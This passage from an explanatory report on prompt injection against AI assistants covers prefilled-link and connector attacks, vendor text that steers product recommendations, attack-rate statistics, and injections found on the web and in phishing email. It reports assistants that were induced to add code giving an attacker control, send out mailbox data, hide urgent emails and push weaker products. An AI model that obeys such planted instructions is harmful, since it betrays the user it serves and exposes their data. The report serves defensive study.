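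Many people also install MCP servers, programs that offer tools and data to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. One of the most popular is Anthropic's Filesystem Server, which lets Claude read and write files on the user's computer. Depending on the settings, Claude may need the user's approval for each file change, so the researchers wrote a prompt that changed no files at first. It began with a request for a harmless picture made of text characters, followed further down by a standing instruction about any program Claude might write later in the session.

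When the user later asked for a small program, Claude wrote it and added a few lines that would connect the user's computer to the attacker. Running the program would have let the attacker execute code on that computer. The user saw only a request to save the file they had just asked for, and had good reason to approve it. The approval step worked as designed but came too late to reveal the problem.

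### Connecting a whole account

Unlike a summary button or a prefilled link, a consent screen gives the assistant ongoing permission to read from another service. The user sees the service's name, a list of permissions and a button to allow them. Most such screens use OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without learning the password. The assistant may read nothing when the user clicks, but the product stores the permission and can use it in any later conversation, usually until someone disconnects the account.

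One click can let an assistant read a user's inbox. Varonis found that Copilot, once connected to a Gmail account, could read the full text of messages, and in a test it retrieved an email that contained a password in plain text. Someone who connects a mailbox to get help with next week's appointments is unlikely to be thinking about a password a colleague sent two years ago. The permission also covers future mail, including messages from senders the user doesn't know.

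The CoSnitch attack combined this permission with a prefilled link. Such a link normally only put the prompt in Copilot Personal's text box, but an undocumented setting in the address made the prompt run immediately. The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot's own explanations of why a prompt could not run by itself. The prompt then made Copilot search the victim's connected accounts and send the results out as part of a web address, which Copilot fetched as it would any page that a user wanted summarised.

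Gmail and OAuth both worked as intended, and the user had agreed to let Copilot read their mail. Varonis argues that the flaw was the assumption that every use of a connector starts with the user. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, about eight months before Microsoft released the fixes, and has seen no evidence of a real attack.

The number of connected accounts largely determines how much data a malicious link can reach. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Rovo, the AI assistant from the business software company Atlassian. Rovo searches Atlassian's own products and can connect to more than 50 other platforms, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Clicking a prefilled link ran the attacker's prompt without a warning, and a built-in research tool that browses the web could send the data out. The researchers rarely had to bypass any safeguard.

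Atlassian has fixed the flaw. Varonis advises its customers to disconnect services they don't use and to keep legal, personnel and financial records out of Rovo's reach. The advice is sound, though Varonis has products to sell, and following it limits the main selling point of an assistant like Rovo, its ability to search everything at once.

### Should a prefilled prompt run or wait?

In most of these thefts, the product ran a stranger's prompt before the user could see it. If it had put the prompt in the text box and waited, a single click would only have opened a page.

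In Claude's web version, a link filled in the prompt but the user had to press Enter to send it, while in the desktop application a link sent the prompt immediately. The researchers used the same method to extract conversations from both, so the main difference was whether the user had a chance to stop the prompt from being sent.

ChatGPT once ran prefilled prompts too, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). Tenable reported this in April 2025, and OpenAI announced a fix for all users two weeks later, but Tenable found that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic sending that use browser information about where a request comes from. eeriemyxi, a hobbyist who wrote a small script that makes ChatGPT send such prompts anyway, says in *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (2026) that ChatGPT deliberately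 leaves them unsent for security reasons. This is weak evidence, but it fits OpenAI's statement.

When a link contains a prompt, most of the large products for which there is good information now require the user to send it. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Desktop and Claude Code both describe this behavior. NanoGPT, a smaller service, documents a type of link that sends its prompt when the page loads.

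| Product | Earlier behaviour of a prefilled link | Latest known behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on the web | Ran at once | Waits for the user |
| Claude on the web | Waited, but could hide part of the prompt | Waits, and Anthropic has fixed the hidden text |
| Claude Desktop | Ran at once | Waits, from version 1.1.2321 |
| Claude Code | No reported flaw of this kind | Waits for the user |
| Copilot Personal | Ran at once | Waits, and Microsoft has fixed the setting that bypassed this |
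| Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Ran at once | Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, but Varonis does not specify whether links now wait |
| Rovo | Ran at once | Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast, but Varonis does not specify whether links now wait |
| NanoGPT | Runs at once if the link uses the documented option | Same |

Microsoft describes the prompts behind the summary buttons as running automatically in one place and as filling the text box in another. Both descriptions may be right for different assistants, and a prompt that fills the box is considerably less dangerous than one that runs automatically.

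A link that fills in a prompt and waits for the recipient to submit it is nearly as useful for sharing as one that runs the prompt at once. The recipient still gets the complete prompt and only has to press one more key. Anthropic's suggested uses for Claude Code links, such as the monitoring alert, all work this way. In *Let users share and auto-submit AI Studio prompts with a simple URL*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ruan_Spies asks for links that can also start the prompt, so that people can easily share what AI Studio does. Ruan_Spies adds that Lovable, another AI product, already has such links.

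### Do people read the prompt before they send it?

One objection is that waiting achieves little, because hardly anybody reads a long prompt that is already in the box. Claude Desktop accepts about 14,000 characters from a link, or more than 2,000 words, so an attacker can put a friendly request at the top and the harmful part far below it. Oasis Security exploited a related weakness in Claude Desktop, which showed only the opening lines of long messages after they were sent. In Luz's Claudy Day attack, reading the prompt would not have helped, because part of it was invisible.

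None of these reports measured how many users read a prompt before they pressed Enter. The number probably depends on what the users expected to see. Ana clicked a button to get a summary, and the prompt she finds begins with a request for one, so she will most likely send it. Someone who clicks what looks like an invoice and lands in an AI assistant, with several paragraphs of odd instructions in the text box, has good reason to close the tab. The objection is therefore much stronger for recommendation poisoning than for an attack like Reprompt, where the victim might not have intended to use Copilot.

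A user who reads a link's prompt before submitting it may still miss an attack. Tenable points out that the prompt can ask for a summary of a web page that contains the injection. Even a careful user would see only a short, reasonable request and an address. If the assistant waits for the user to submit the prompt, they have a chance to notice an unfamiliar address, but they would have to be suspicious already.

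Waiting for the user to press Enter is still clearly the better default. Even if four in five people pressed it without reading, the other fifth would escape an attack that would otherwise catch everyone who clicked, and honest users would lose about a second each. The benefit depends on the product showing the whole prompt. If the box hides text, or shows three lines out of two hundred, the user is approving something they haven't seen.

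## Do suggested prompts lead people to expose the assistant to more?

Microsoft says suggested prompts help people discover what an assistant can do, which people facing an empty text box often never find out. Fast Company reported that Microsoft also planned to have Copilot complete half-written prompts, with options such as a catch-up on incoming emails.

Suggested prompts can expose an assistant to more untrusted content in two ways. A suggestion such as "Catch me up on my inbox" can lead the assistant to read messages the user would not have asked it to read. Text the assistant has already read can also shape the next suggestion, which gives a stranger who wrote that text some influence over what the user asks for. Researchers have measured how often people accept suggestions, but apparently not how much more an assistant reads as a result.

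### A broad and a narrow suggestion for the same need

Microsoft's *Chat with Copilot in Outlook* lists sample prompts, some much broader than others. With one, users ask for a summary of the past week's emails about a named project or customer. With another, people with the full Copilot licence ask which unread emails are most important and have Copilot add related context from chats and documents. In its tips for starting the day, Microsoft recommends the prompt "What matters most in my inbox today?"

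Suppose Marek comes back from two days off to 60 unread emails, 34 from colleagues and 26 from outside the company. The outside mail is 9 newsletters, 7 automatic notices from websites, 6 messages from customers and suppliers, and 4 from strangers. He wants to know what has happened with the office move, which his colleague Ana is organising. Her thread has seven messages, one of them from the removal company. Five other emails mention the move, including a quote from a second removal company and a stranger's sales pitch for office furniture.

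| Suggested prompt | Messages loaded | From outside the company | From strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise my inbox" | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| "Summarise my unread mail about the office move" | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| "Summarise this thread from Ana" | 7 | 1 | 0 |

These counts are based on the assumption that the assistant loads every matching unread message. The difference would be smaller in a product that loaded only the ten best matches.

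All three prompts would answer Marek's question. The inbox summary might also alert him to an urgent customer complaint that he would not have known to ask about, but it loads 26 outside messages instead of one. The second request includes the furniture seller's message because it mentions an office move, whereas an outsider would normally need someone to add them to Ana's thread.

A suggestion can also make a request narrower. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)* describes a side panel that suggests prompts about the open email thread. Someone who was about to type "Is there anything I need to deal with?" might tap the suggestion to summarize the thread instead, and Gemini would then read less. So the effect on exposure depends heavily on which prompts a product suggests.

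### How often do people accept suggestions?

An older figure comes from Smart Reply, a Google feature that offered short replies to an email, typically three at a time. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) reported in *Smart Reply* that the feature assisted with 10 percent of all mobile responses in the email app Inbox by Gmail. Tapping a reply did not make the system read anything further, so this is evidence about people's willingness to accept suggestions, not about exposure.

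According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), Google's Smart Reply suggested replies only when a classifier estimated that the user was likely to write a short one, and offered none for spam, newsletters and promotional mail. Google did this to reduce clutter and save computing power. The same rule would keep an assistant from offering to summarise much of the mail that strangers send.

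People seem to accept suggestions more often when they are asking questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tested a system that answers users' questions about computer-generated plans. Users picked 61.7 percent of their 1,679 questions from the suggestions.

An experiment with a news chatbot, *What's The Latest?* (2021), is more informative because one group saw no suggestions. That group typed an average of 2.2 questions each. People who saw randomly chosen suggestions clicked 8.2 of them and typed 1.1 questions of their own, while people who saw better-chosen suggestions clicked 11.9 and typed 1.5. The total rose from about 2 questions to between 9 and 13. The differences in typed questions were not statistically significant, so the suggestions seem mostly to have added questions rather than replaced them. The effect could be much smaller for a work mailbox, which people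 may be less inclined to browse than the news.

Google and Bing suggest further questions in a panel called "People Also Ask", which *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) describes as offering questions for the next step of a search rather than addressing the current need. The source gives no figure for how many people click on them.

The timing of a prompt also affects whether people take it up. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional programmers, in which an assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality. The programmers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that appeared just after they had committed a piece of work (saved it as finished), but dismissed 62 percent of those that followed an AI edit they had just declined. The study was small and tested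 a tool from JetBrains, where two of the researchers work, but it suggests that a product can raise uptake considerably by timing its suggestions well.

### What a study of exposure would have to count

None of these studies counted what the assistant read, and uptake alone cannot provide the answer. Suppose a user accepts n suggestions a week, each of which loads s outside messages on average. If the requests they replace would have loaded r outside messages each, weekly exposure rises by

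n × (s − r)

If Marek accepts an inbox summary every working day and each day's mail looks like the example, s is 26. If he would otherwise have asked about one thread like Ana's each day, r is 1, and the suggestions add 5 × 25 = 125 outside messages a week. They add 130 if he would otherwise have asked the assistant nothing, and none if he would have typed the same request himself. The uptake studies mostly estimate n.

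An experiment could measure the whole effect by taking users of one assistant who have connected similar accounts and randomly assigning them to see broad suggestions, narrow ones or none. Over several weeks, the researchers would count the items the product placed in each user's context and how many of them outsiders had written or could have altered.

Randomized trials of suggested prompts would have to include users who never tapped a suggestion, because leaving them out would make the comparison no longer random. They would also have to count what the assistant read for typed requests, since suggestions may teach people to write similar requests. They should record whether users found what they needed, too. Otherwise, a suggestion that led the assistant to read less but miss a customer's complaint would look like a pure gain in safety.

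### Suggestions written from other people's text

Smart Reply picked its suggestions from a set of existing replies, so the sender of an email could influence which ones appeared but could not add new ones. Many products now have a language model write suggestions to fit what is on the screen. This makes the suggestions more relevant but also gives whoever wrote the page or email more influence over them.

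The source code that Mozilla publishes for Firefox includes instructions for a model to suggest messages the user might want to send next. The model receives details of the current tab and the conversation so far, and each suggestion must be under eight words. This limit is a useful safeguard because the user can read the entire suggestion at a glance and there is no room for a long hidden instruction. But a suggestion as short as "Summarise my inbox" can still lead the user to expose a lot to the assistant.

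Microsoft has given two descriptions of what the suggestions in its Edge browser are based on. In one version of its help page *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge*, Microsoft says that Copilot writes them from the content of the current page and the open tabs. In another version, it says that Edge uses only the page's title and web address. The site's owner also writes the title, but a title gives an attacker far less room than a whole page.

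Gmail gives anyone who can send an email a similar way to put text in front of the assistant. When Gemini detects an event in a message, an "Add to calendar" button appears above the message, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*. Clicking it copies the details into the user's calendar, where Gemini may read them again when the user next asks about their day.

When a user accepts a suggested prompt, the assistant normally receives it as the user's own request, as it does the text of a prefilled link. A stranger who could influence the suggestion would therefore gain some of the user's authority. These product descriptions show that outside text can influence suggestions, but they don't report anyone exploiting this.

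Amazon lets advertisers influence suggested prompts as part of its advertising business. Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced suggested questions that appear beside products and may open a conversation with Rufus, its shopping assistant. Amazon generates them partly from sellers' product pages and charges the advertiser for clicks. Advertisers do not write the prompts, as PPC Land points out, and Amazon enrols their campaigns automatically. This is advertising rather than prompt injection, because Amazon runs the system and sellers can influence it only through their own material. Amazon also tells advertisers how often each prompt appeared and was clicked, so at least one company already has detailed data on uptake.

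### When an outside company steers the proposal

A proactive assistant can propose a whole decision, such as which product to buy, with reasons and an offer to help with the next step. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could take over such proposals by controlling only the text about its own product. The company could not see the user's private information or change the assistant's permissions or the published facts about any product.

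The researchers added instructions to the product's text, presented as a message from the platform. These steered the assistant in three ways:

- **Target Control** keeps the company's product at the centre of the proposal.
- **Private Binding** tells the assistant to look up what it knows about the user and connect it to features the product really has.
- **Prospective Support** has the assistant offer specific help with the product, such as a setup checklist.

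Private Binding is the cleverest of these. The company knows its product but not the customer, while the assistant has the customer's notes and preferences. An instruction that is the same for every user leads the assistant to use that information to write a personal sales pitch.

Each test gave the assistant a choice of three products. The tests covered 24 kinds of task, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 task blocks per condition. The company's product was sometimes the strongest of the three, sometimes roughly equal to the others and sometimes clearly weaker, but it always met the user's core requirements. GPT-5 was the main assistant, and six language models took turns playing the user.

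The researchers ran these tests in three simulated environments. In PARE, the assistant can consult notes as the user works in various apps. In TGL, it first decides whether to step in. ProPerSim automatically retrieves memories about the user. The table gives averages across the six simulated users for neutral product text and for the full injection.

| Environment | Assistant recommended the product | User accepted the product | Rise in acceptance, in percentage points |
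|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 |

Acceptance rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. With neutral text, none of the simulated users accepted the product when it was the weaker option, but with the injection, between 12.5 and 89.6 percent did, depending on the combination. In one example, the assistant had advised against Rivo, networking software that cost more than both rivals. After the injection, it recommended Rivo, citing the user's wish to avoid changes for their clients, and the user accepted.

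Wang and colleagues also tested five assistants other than GPT-5, with GPT-5 as the user, and acceptance still rose by an average of 27 to 33 points, depending on the environment.

#### What made the proposals persuasive

Personalised proposals are often longer and more detailed, which might explain their success. To check this, the researchers took 43 pairs of proposals that the assistant had written in PARE, altered some, and showed them again to a simulated user. The user accepted 55.8 percent of the proposals written under Target Control alone. Shortening them reduced acceptance to 18.6 percent, but more than doubling their length raised it only to 60.5 percent. Proposals that also used Private Binding were shorter than the originals, and the user accepted 90.7 percent of them.

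Simulated users rejected every proposal that specified the wrong configuration for their needs, however detailed it was. This is not very surprising, because each user had a list of four requirements to check proposals against. The comparison of lengths is better evidence that correctly matching a user's needs persuades more than adding detail.

Private Binding may matter less for other assistants. When Gemini 3 Pro was the assistant in PARE, adding Prospective Support to Target Control raised acceptance more than adding Private Binding did.

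#### Would real people accept?

Wang and colleagues caution that their acceptance rates describe simulated users and are not estimates for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports that caution. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people and pushed back less when something went wrong. The assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with the models.

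Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Wang and colleagues used six models, so their results don't rely on one unusual simulator, but the results could still reflect a tendency that all six share.

A cooperative user probably inflates the effect of the injection, because a user who follows more of the assistant's advice will accept the company's product more often. A user who rejects vague proposals could inflate it too. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) reports that PARE's simulated user was told to reject such proposals. If Wang and colleagues kept that instruction, it would have favoured the injected proposals, which were more specific.

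The change in the assistant's own recommendations is firmer evidence because it depends much less on how realistic the user is. In PARE, the injection made GPT-5 recommend the company's product almost every time. The researchers did not test whether the injected text would get past a product's security filters.

An assistant that promotes something can sway real people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those using an assistant told to promote them. When the assistant only listed the sponsored books first, the figure was 26.8 percent, so most of the effect came from what it wrote. Adding a warning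 and a "Sponsored" label to the promoting assistant lowered its figure to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant drop.

In that experiment, the researchers gave the assistant its instructions directly, and choosing a book had low stakes. Nobody has yet tested with real people whether an outside company's text can produce a similar effect. Wang and colleagues also counted accepted products, not what the assistant read. Each time a company persuaded a user to connect a mailbox or open a shared folder, exposure would increase directly, but their experiments did not include such a goal.

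## How much does wider reading raise the chance of a successful attack?

If Marek accepts an inbox summary every working day, his assistant reads about 125 more outside messages a week. The danger this adds depends on how many of those messages carry an injection and how often the assistant obeys one. A short formula combines these quantities:

P = 1 − (1 − qp)^n

An assistant reads n items over some period, and q is the share of them that carry an attack. The attack success rate, p, is the share of attacks that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. Each item does harm with probability qp, so all n items are harmless with probability (1 − qp)^n. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore P = 1 − (1 − qp)^n.

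### A year of reading

Suppose, for illustration, that one item in 10,000 carries an attack and that 1 percent of attacks succeed. An assistant that reads 200 items a day reads 73,000 in a year, of which about seven carry attacks. The chance of at least one successful attack that year is about 7 percent. An assistant that reads 5 items a day reads 1,825 in a year, and the chance is about 0.18 percent.

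While P is small, it roughly equals n × q × p. The assistant that reads 200 items a day therefore has nearly 40 times the risk of the other. Lowering q or p barely changes this ratio, but it shrinks the absolute difference roughly in proportion.

| Share of items with an attack (q) | Attack success rate (p) | Yearly risk at 200 items a day | Yearly risk at 5 items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
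| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 52% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 97% | 8.7% |

Reading more of a colleague's email adds little risk. It raises the number of messages read (n) but lowers the share that carry an attack (q), so the assistant reads hardly any more attacks. The added risk comes mainly from outside content. If one outside message in 10,000 carries an attack and 1 percent of attacks succeed, reading an extra 125 outside messages a week adds about 0.6 percentage points to Marek's risk of a successful attack over 48 working weeks.

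The formula leaves out the size of the loss. A flan recipe counts the same as a stolen mailbox.

### When attacks are not independent

The formula assumes that each item is an independent attempt with the same chance of success, but an attacker who fails can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, rising to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred.

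If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The observed rate after a hundred was only 63 percent, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others and that repeated attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. Assuming independence therefore somewhat overstates the effect of repetition, though 63 percent is still alarming for anyone an attacker has singled out.

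Attacks on different users are not independent either, because everyone who uses a product relies on the same few models. Suppose that p averages 1 percent because one method in a hundred always works and the others never do, and that all attackers in a given year use the same method. Averaged over many years, the risk at 200 items a day is then 1 percent instead of 7 percent, while the risk at 5 items a day stays near 0.17 percent. But the harm is concentrated in the years when the method works. In such a year, it succeeds against more than 99.9 percent of the people whose assistants read 200 items a day, and about 17 percent of those whose assistants read 5.

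Those figures assume that nobody fixes the flaw during the year. Makers usually fix such flaws once they learn of them, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. With a narrower default, fewer assistants will have read an attack by the time the fix arrives.

Attackers also adapt, so q and p tend to rise together. An attacker who finds a method that works has good reason to use it more often. Attackers can also word their messages so that the assistant's search is more likely to retrieve them, as EchoLeak's researchers did. This makes attacks more common among the items the assistant retrieves than in the mailbox as a whole.

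### How often does an injection work?

Much of the public evidence on p comes from a competition whose results appeared in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved assistants with tools for tasks such as email and shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

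Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of having done so.

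Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 percent of attempts. The rate was 4.8 percent for assistants with tools, 3.1 percent for agents operating a computer and 2.5 percent for coding agents. Rates varied more between models than between these three settings. Attacks succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K2. The rates for Anthropic's three models were much lower, at 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Participants succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, and successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate as they made more attempts.

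These rates may be higher than those in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, while a stranger who sends an email usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as a measure of how often attacks happen.

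In another respect the rates are too low. They include every attempt, even a beginner's first, but a real attacker can experiment on their own account and send only what worked. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The last row of the table above, with p at 50 percent, therefore reasonably describes a proven attack that someone copies and sends, even if only 1 percent of all attempts on the model succeed.

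An attack that works on one product can also work on others. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL did. One group of nearly identical prompts, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A shared method could therefore realistically work on a large share of users.

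Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's account of its tests of the model. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

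If 2.0 percent is the rate after 15 attempts, the average rate for a single attempt must be between about 0.13 and 2.0 percent. The illustrative value of 1 percent falls in that range, though it may be too high for Opus 5.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 5

In August 2026, two very different attack success rates circulated for Opus 5 in Claude Code. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded (Cornelißen, 2026, *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*). The product was in auto mode, its default, in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), then reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack had succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of runs. Anthropic told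 Rehberger that the product was working as designed (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*).

Cornelißen argues that both figures are correct, which is plausible because they measure different things. The commissioned test estimates how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeds, while Rehberger set out to find one attack that would succeed.

Even attacks like those in the commissioned test could sometimes succeed, despite the measured rate of 0.00 percent. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent would be consistent with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, and treating the test as 72 attempts raises the limit to about 4 percent. If one item in 10,000 carried an attack, an assistant that reads 200 items a day would have a yearly risk of a successful attack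 of at most 3 percent using the lower limit, or 26 percent using the higher one. The true risk could be far below either figure.

wunderwuzzi adds that the test does not seem to have a published benchmark name, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely its scenarios resemble what attackers do. The commissioned test is still the better guide to unsophisticated attacks sent to everybody. It is a poor guide to what a skilled person can achieve against one product.

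### How many items carry an attack?

Researchers know less about q than about p. The best figures are for public web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, which is about a twelfth of the illustrative value of q. All the pages came from 285 sites, and injections were rarer on the most popular sites.

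The researchers found more injections through two other search services, for a total of 15,387. The table groups the main purposes by how much they could harm an ordinary user. Some injections had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the output, for example with random numbers | 8,469 | Mostly harmless to the user |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | Mostly harmless to the user |
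| Exposing AI bots, for example by asking for a code word | 3,096 | Mostly harmless to the user |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | Promotional |
| Running commands, such as deleting a database | 157 | Malicious |
| Extracting secrets or the assistant's own instructions | 13 | Malicious |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Unclear |

Many of these injections came from site owners who wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their text. An assistant that followed one might give a useless summary but would do its user no other harm. The promotional injections resemble the prompts that Microsoft found in links from 31 companies. Of the 13 attempts to extract information, nine targeted the assistant's own instructions and only four targeted secrets.

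Google's security researchers found a similar mixture when they scanned several versions of the same archive. It included pranks, promotional text, instructions telling AI systems to stay away, and helpful guidance on how to summarise a page. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and the researchers saw few signs of the advanced methods that others had published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, and they would triple in a year if that pace continued.

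Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well injections from their collection worked. They took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages, each in four formats. The closed-source models, such as GPT, followed the injected instructions in 0.6 percent of runs, and the smallest models did so in 4.2 percent. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. Across all 13 models, the injections succeeded in 3.9 percent of runs when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1 percent when they kept its HTML code. The code shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, which makes it look suspicious, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. The format in which a product loads a page is therefore another default that affects safety, and users rarely see it.

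The risk from ordinary web pages is low by these numbers. At most 151 pages contained injections that tried to run commands or extract information. If an assistant reads 200 random pages a day and obeys 0.6 percent of such injections, the yearly chance that one succeeds is about 0.006 percent. The search would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording or most other languages, and those shown only to AI visitors. But even if it missed 99 of every 100 such injections, the yearly chance would be about 0.6 percent.

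#### Email

Email is more worrying because the sender chooses who receives it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on phishing messages that the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. The messages combined an attachment for the human reader, which would lead to stolen passwords or malware, with hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. An inbox summary might then recommend the email to someone who had ignored it.

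In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority to its summary about changing a supplier's payment details. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, notes that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the product prepares the email. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The attackers sent fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with invisible instructions for email agents.

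Unlike most of the attacks in earlier sections, these came from real criminals. But Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was, and a few examples are not enough to estimate q. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026. If one in 10,000 had carried an injection, there would have been 830,000 such emails. Phishing is only part of the mail people receive, and filters remove much of it, so one in 10,000 is probably too high for everything a typical assistant reads today, though it could be too low for a financial controller's assistant.

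Counting injections in email is also difficult. Microsoft (2026) searched for messages containing a type of invisible character that can hide instructions for an AI. The first search kept matching the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and people studying the technique.

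On 9 February 2026, the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The sample the researchers examined contained no instructions for AI. The senders were advertising dubious business loans and had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them. An estimate of q based on the raw count would have been far too high. The case shows that bulk senders can adopt a technique from AI security research almost overnight, so q could rise just as fast if injections became profitable.

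### Can injection be solved?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can prevent every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant should help if the approval is real, but an attacker could send exactly the same email, and the assistant may have no evidence to tell the two apart. A rule that rejects such claims will block real approvals, and accepting them will let forged ones through.

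They build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. An attacker can lie about any of these. Even if the assistant gets all five right, the attacker can mislead it about the user's interests, for example by claiming that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting.

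This argument would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, because the false claim is part of the data. To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act. Two classifiers designed to detect injections did little or no better than chance at telling the versions apart. In another experiment, fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, but attacks that an automated process kept revising to suit the context succeeded 96.7 percent of the time.

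The argument is informal and, like the theorem about instructions and data, rules out only perfect protection. An assistant could look for evidence, for instance by checking the approval against the company's records. Human employees face forged approvals too, and companies limit the damage with procedures such as calling the supplier before changing a bank account.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic is more optimistic. According to wunderwuzzi's summary, he argues that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to approximately zero. The layers are the model's training, probes that examine what it reads, and a classifier that judges the intent of its actions. If training stopped 95 percent of attacks and each of the other two layers stopped 90 percent of the attacks that reached it, only one attack in 2,000 would succeed.

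That multiplication works only if the layers fail on different attacks. An attacker who studies a product will look for something that passes all of them, as EchoLeak's researchers did with Microsoft's safeguards. Google and OpenAI are less hopeful than Cherny. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted injection may never be fully solved.

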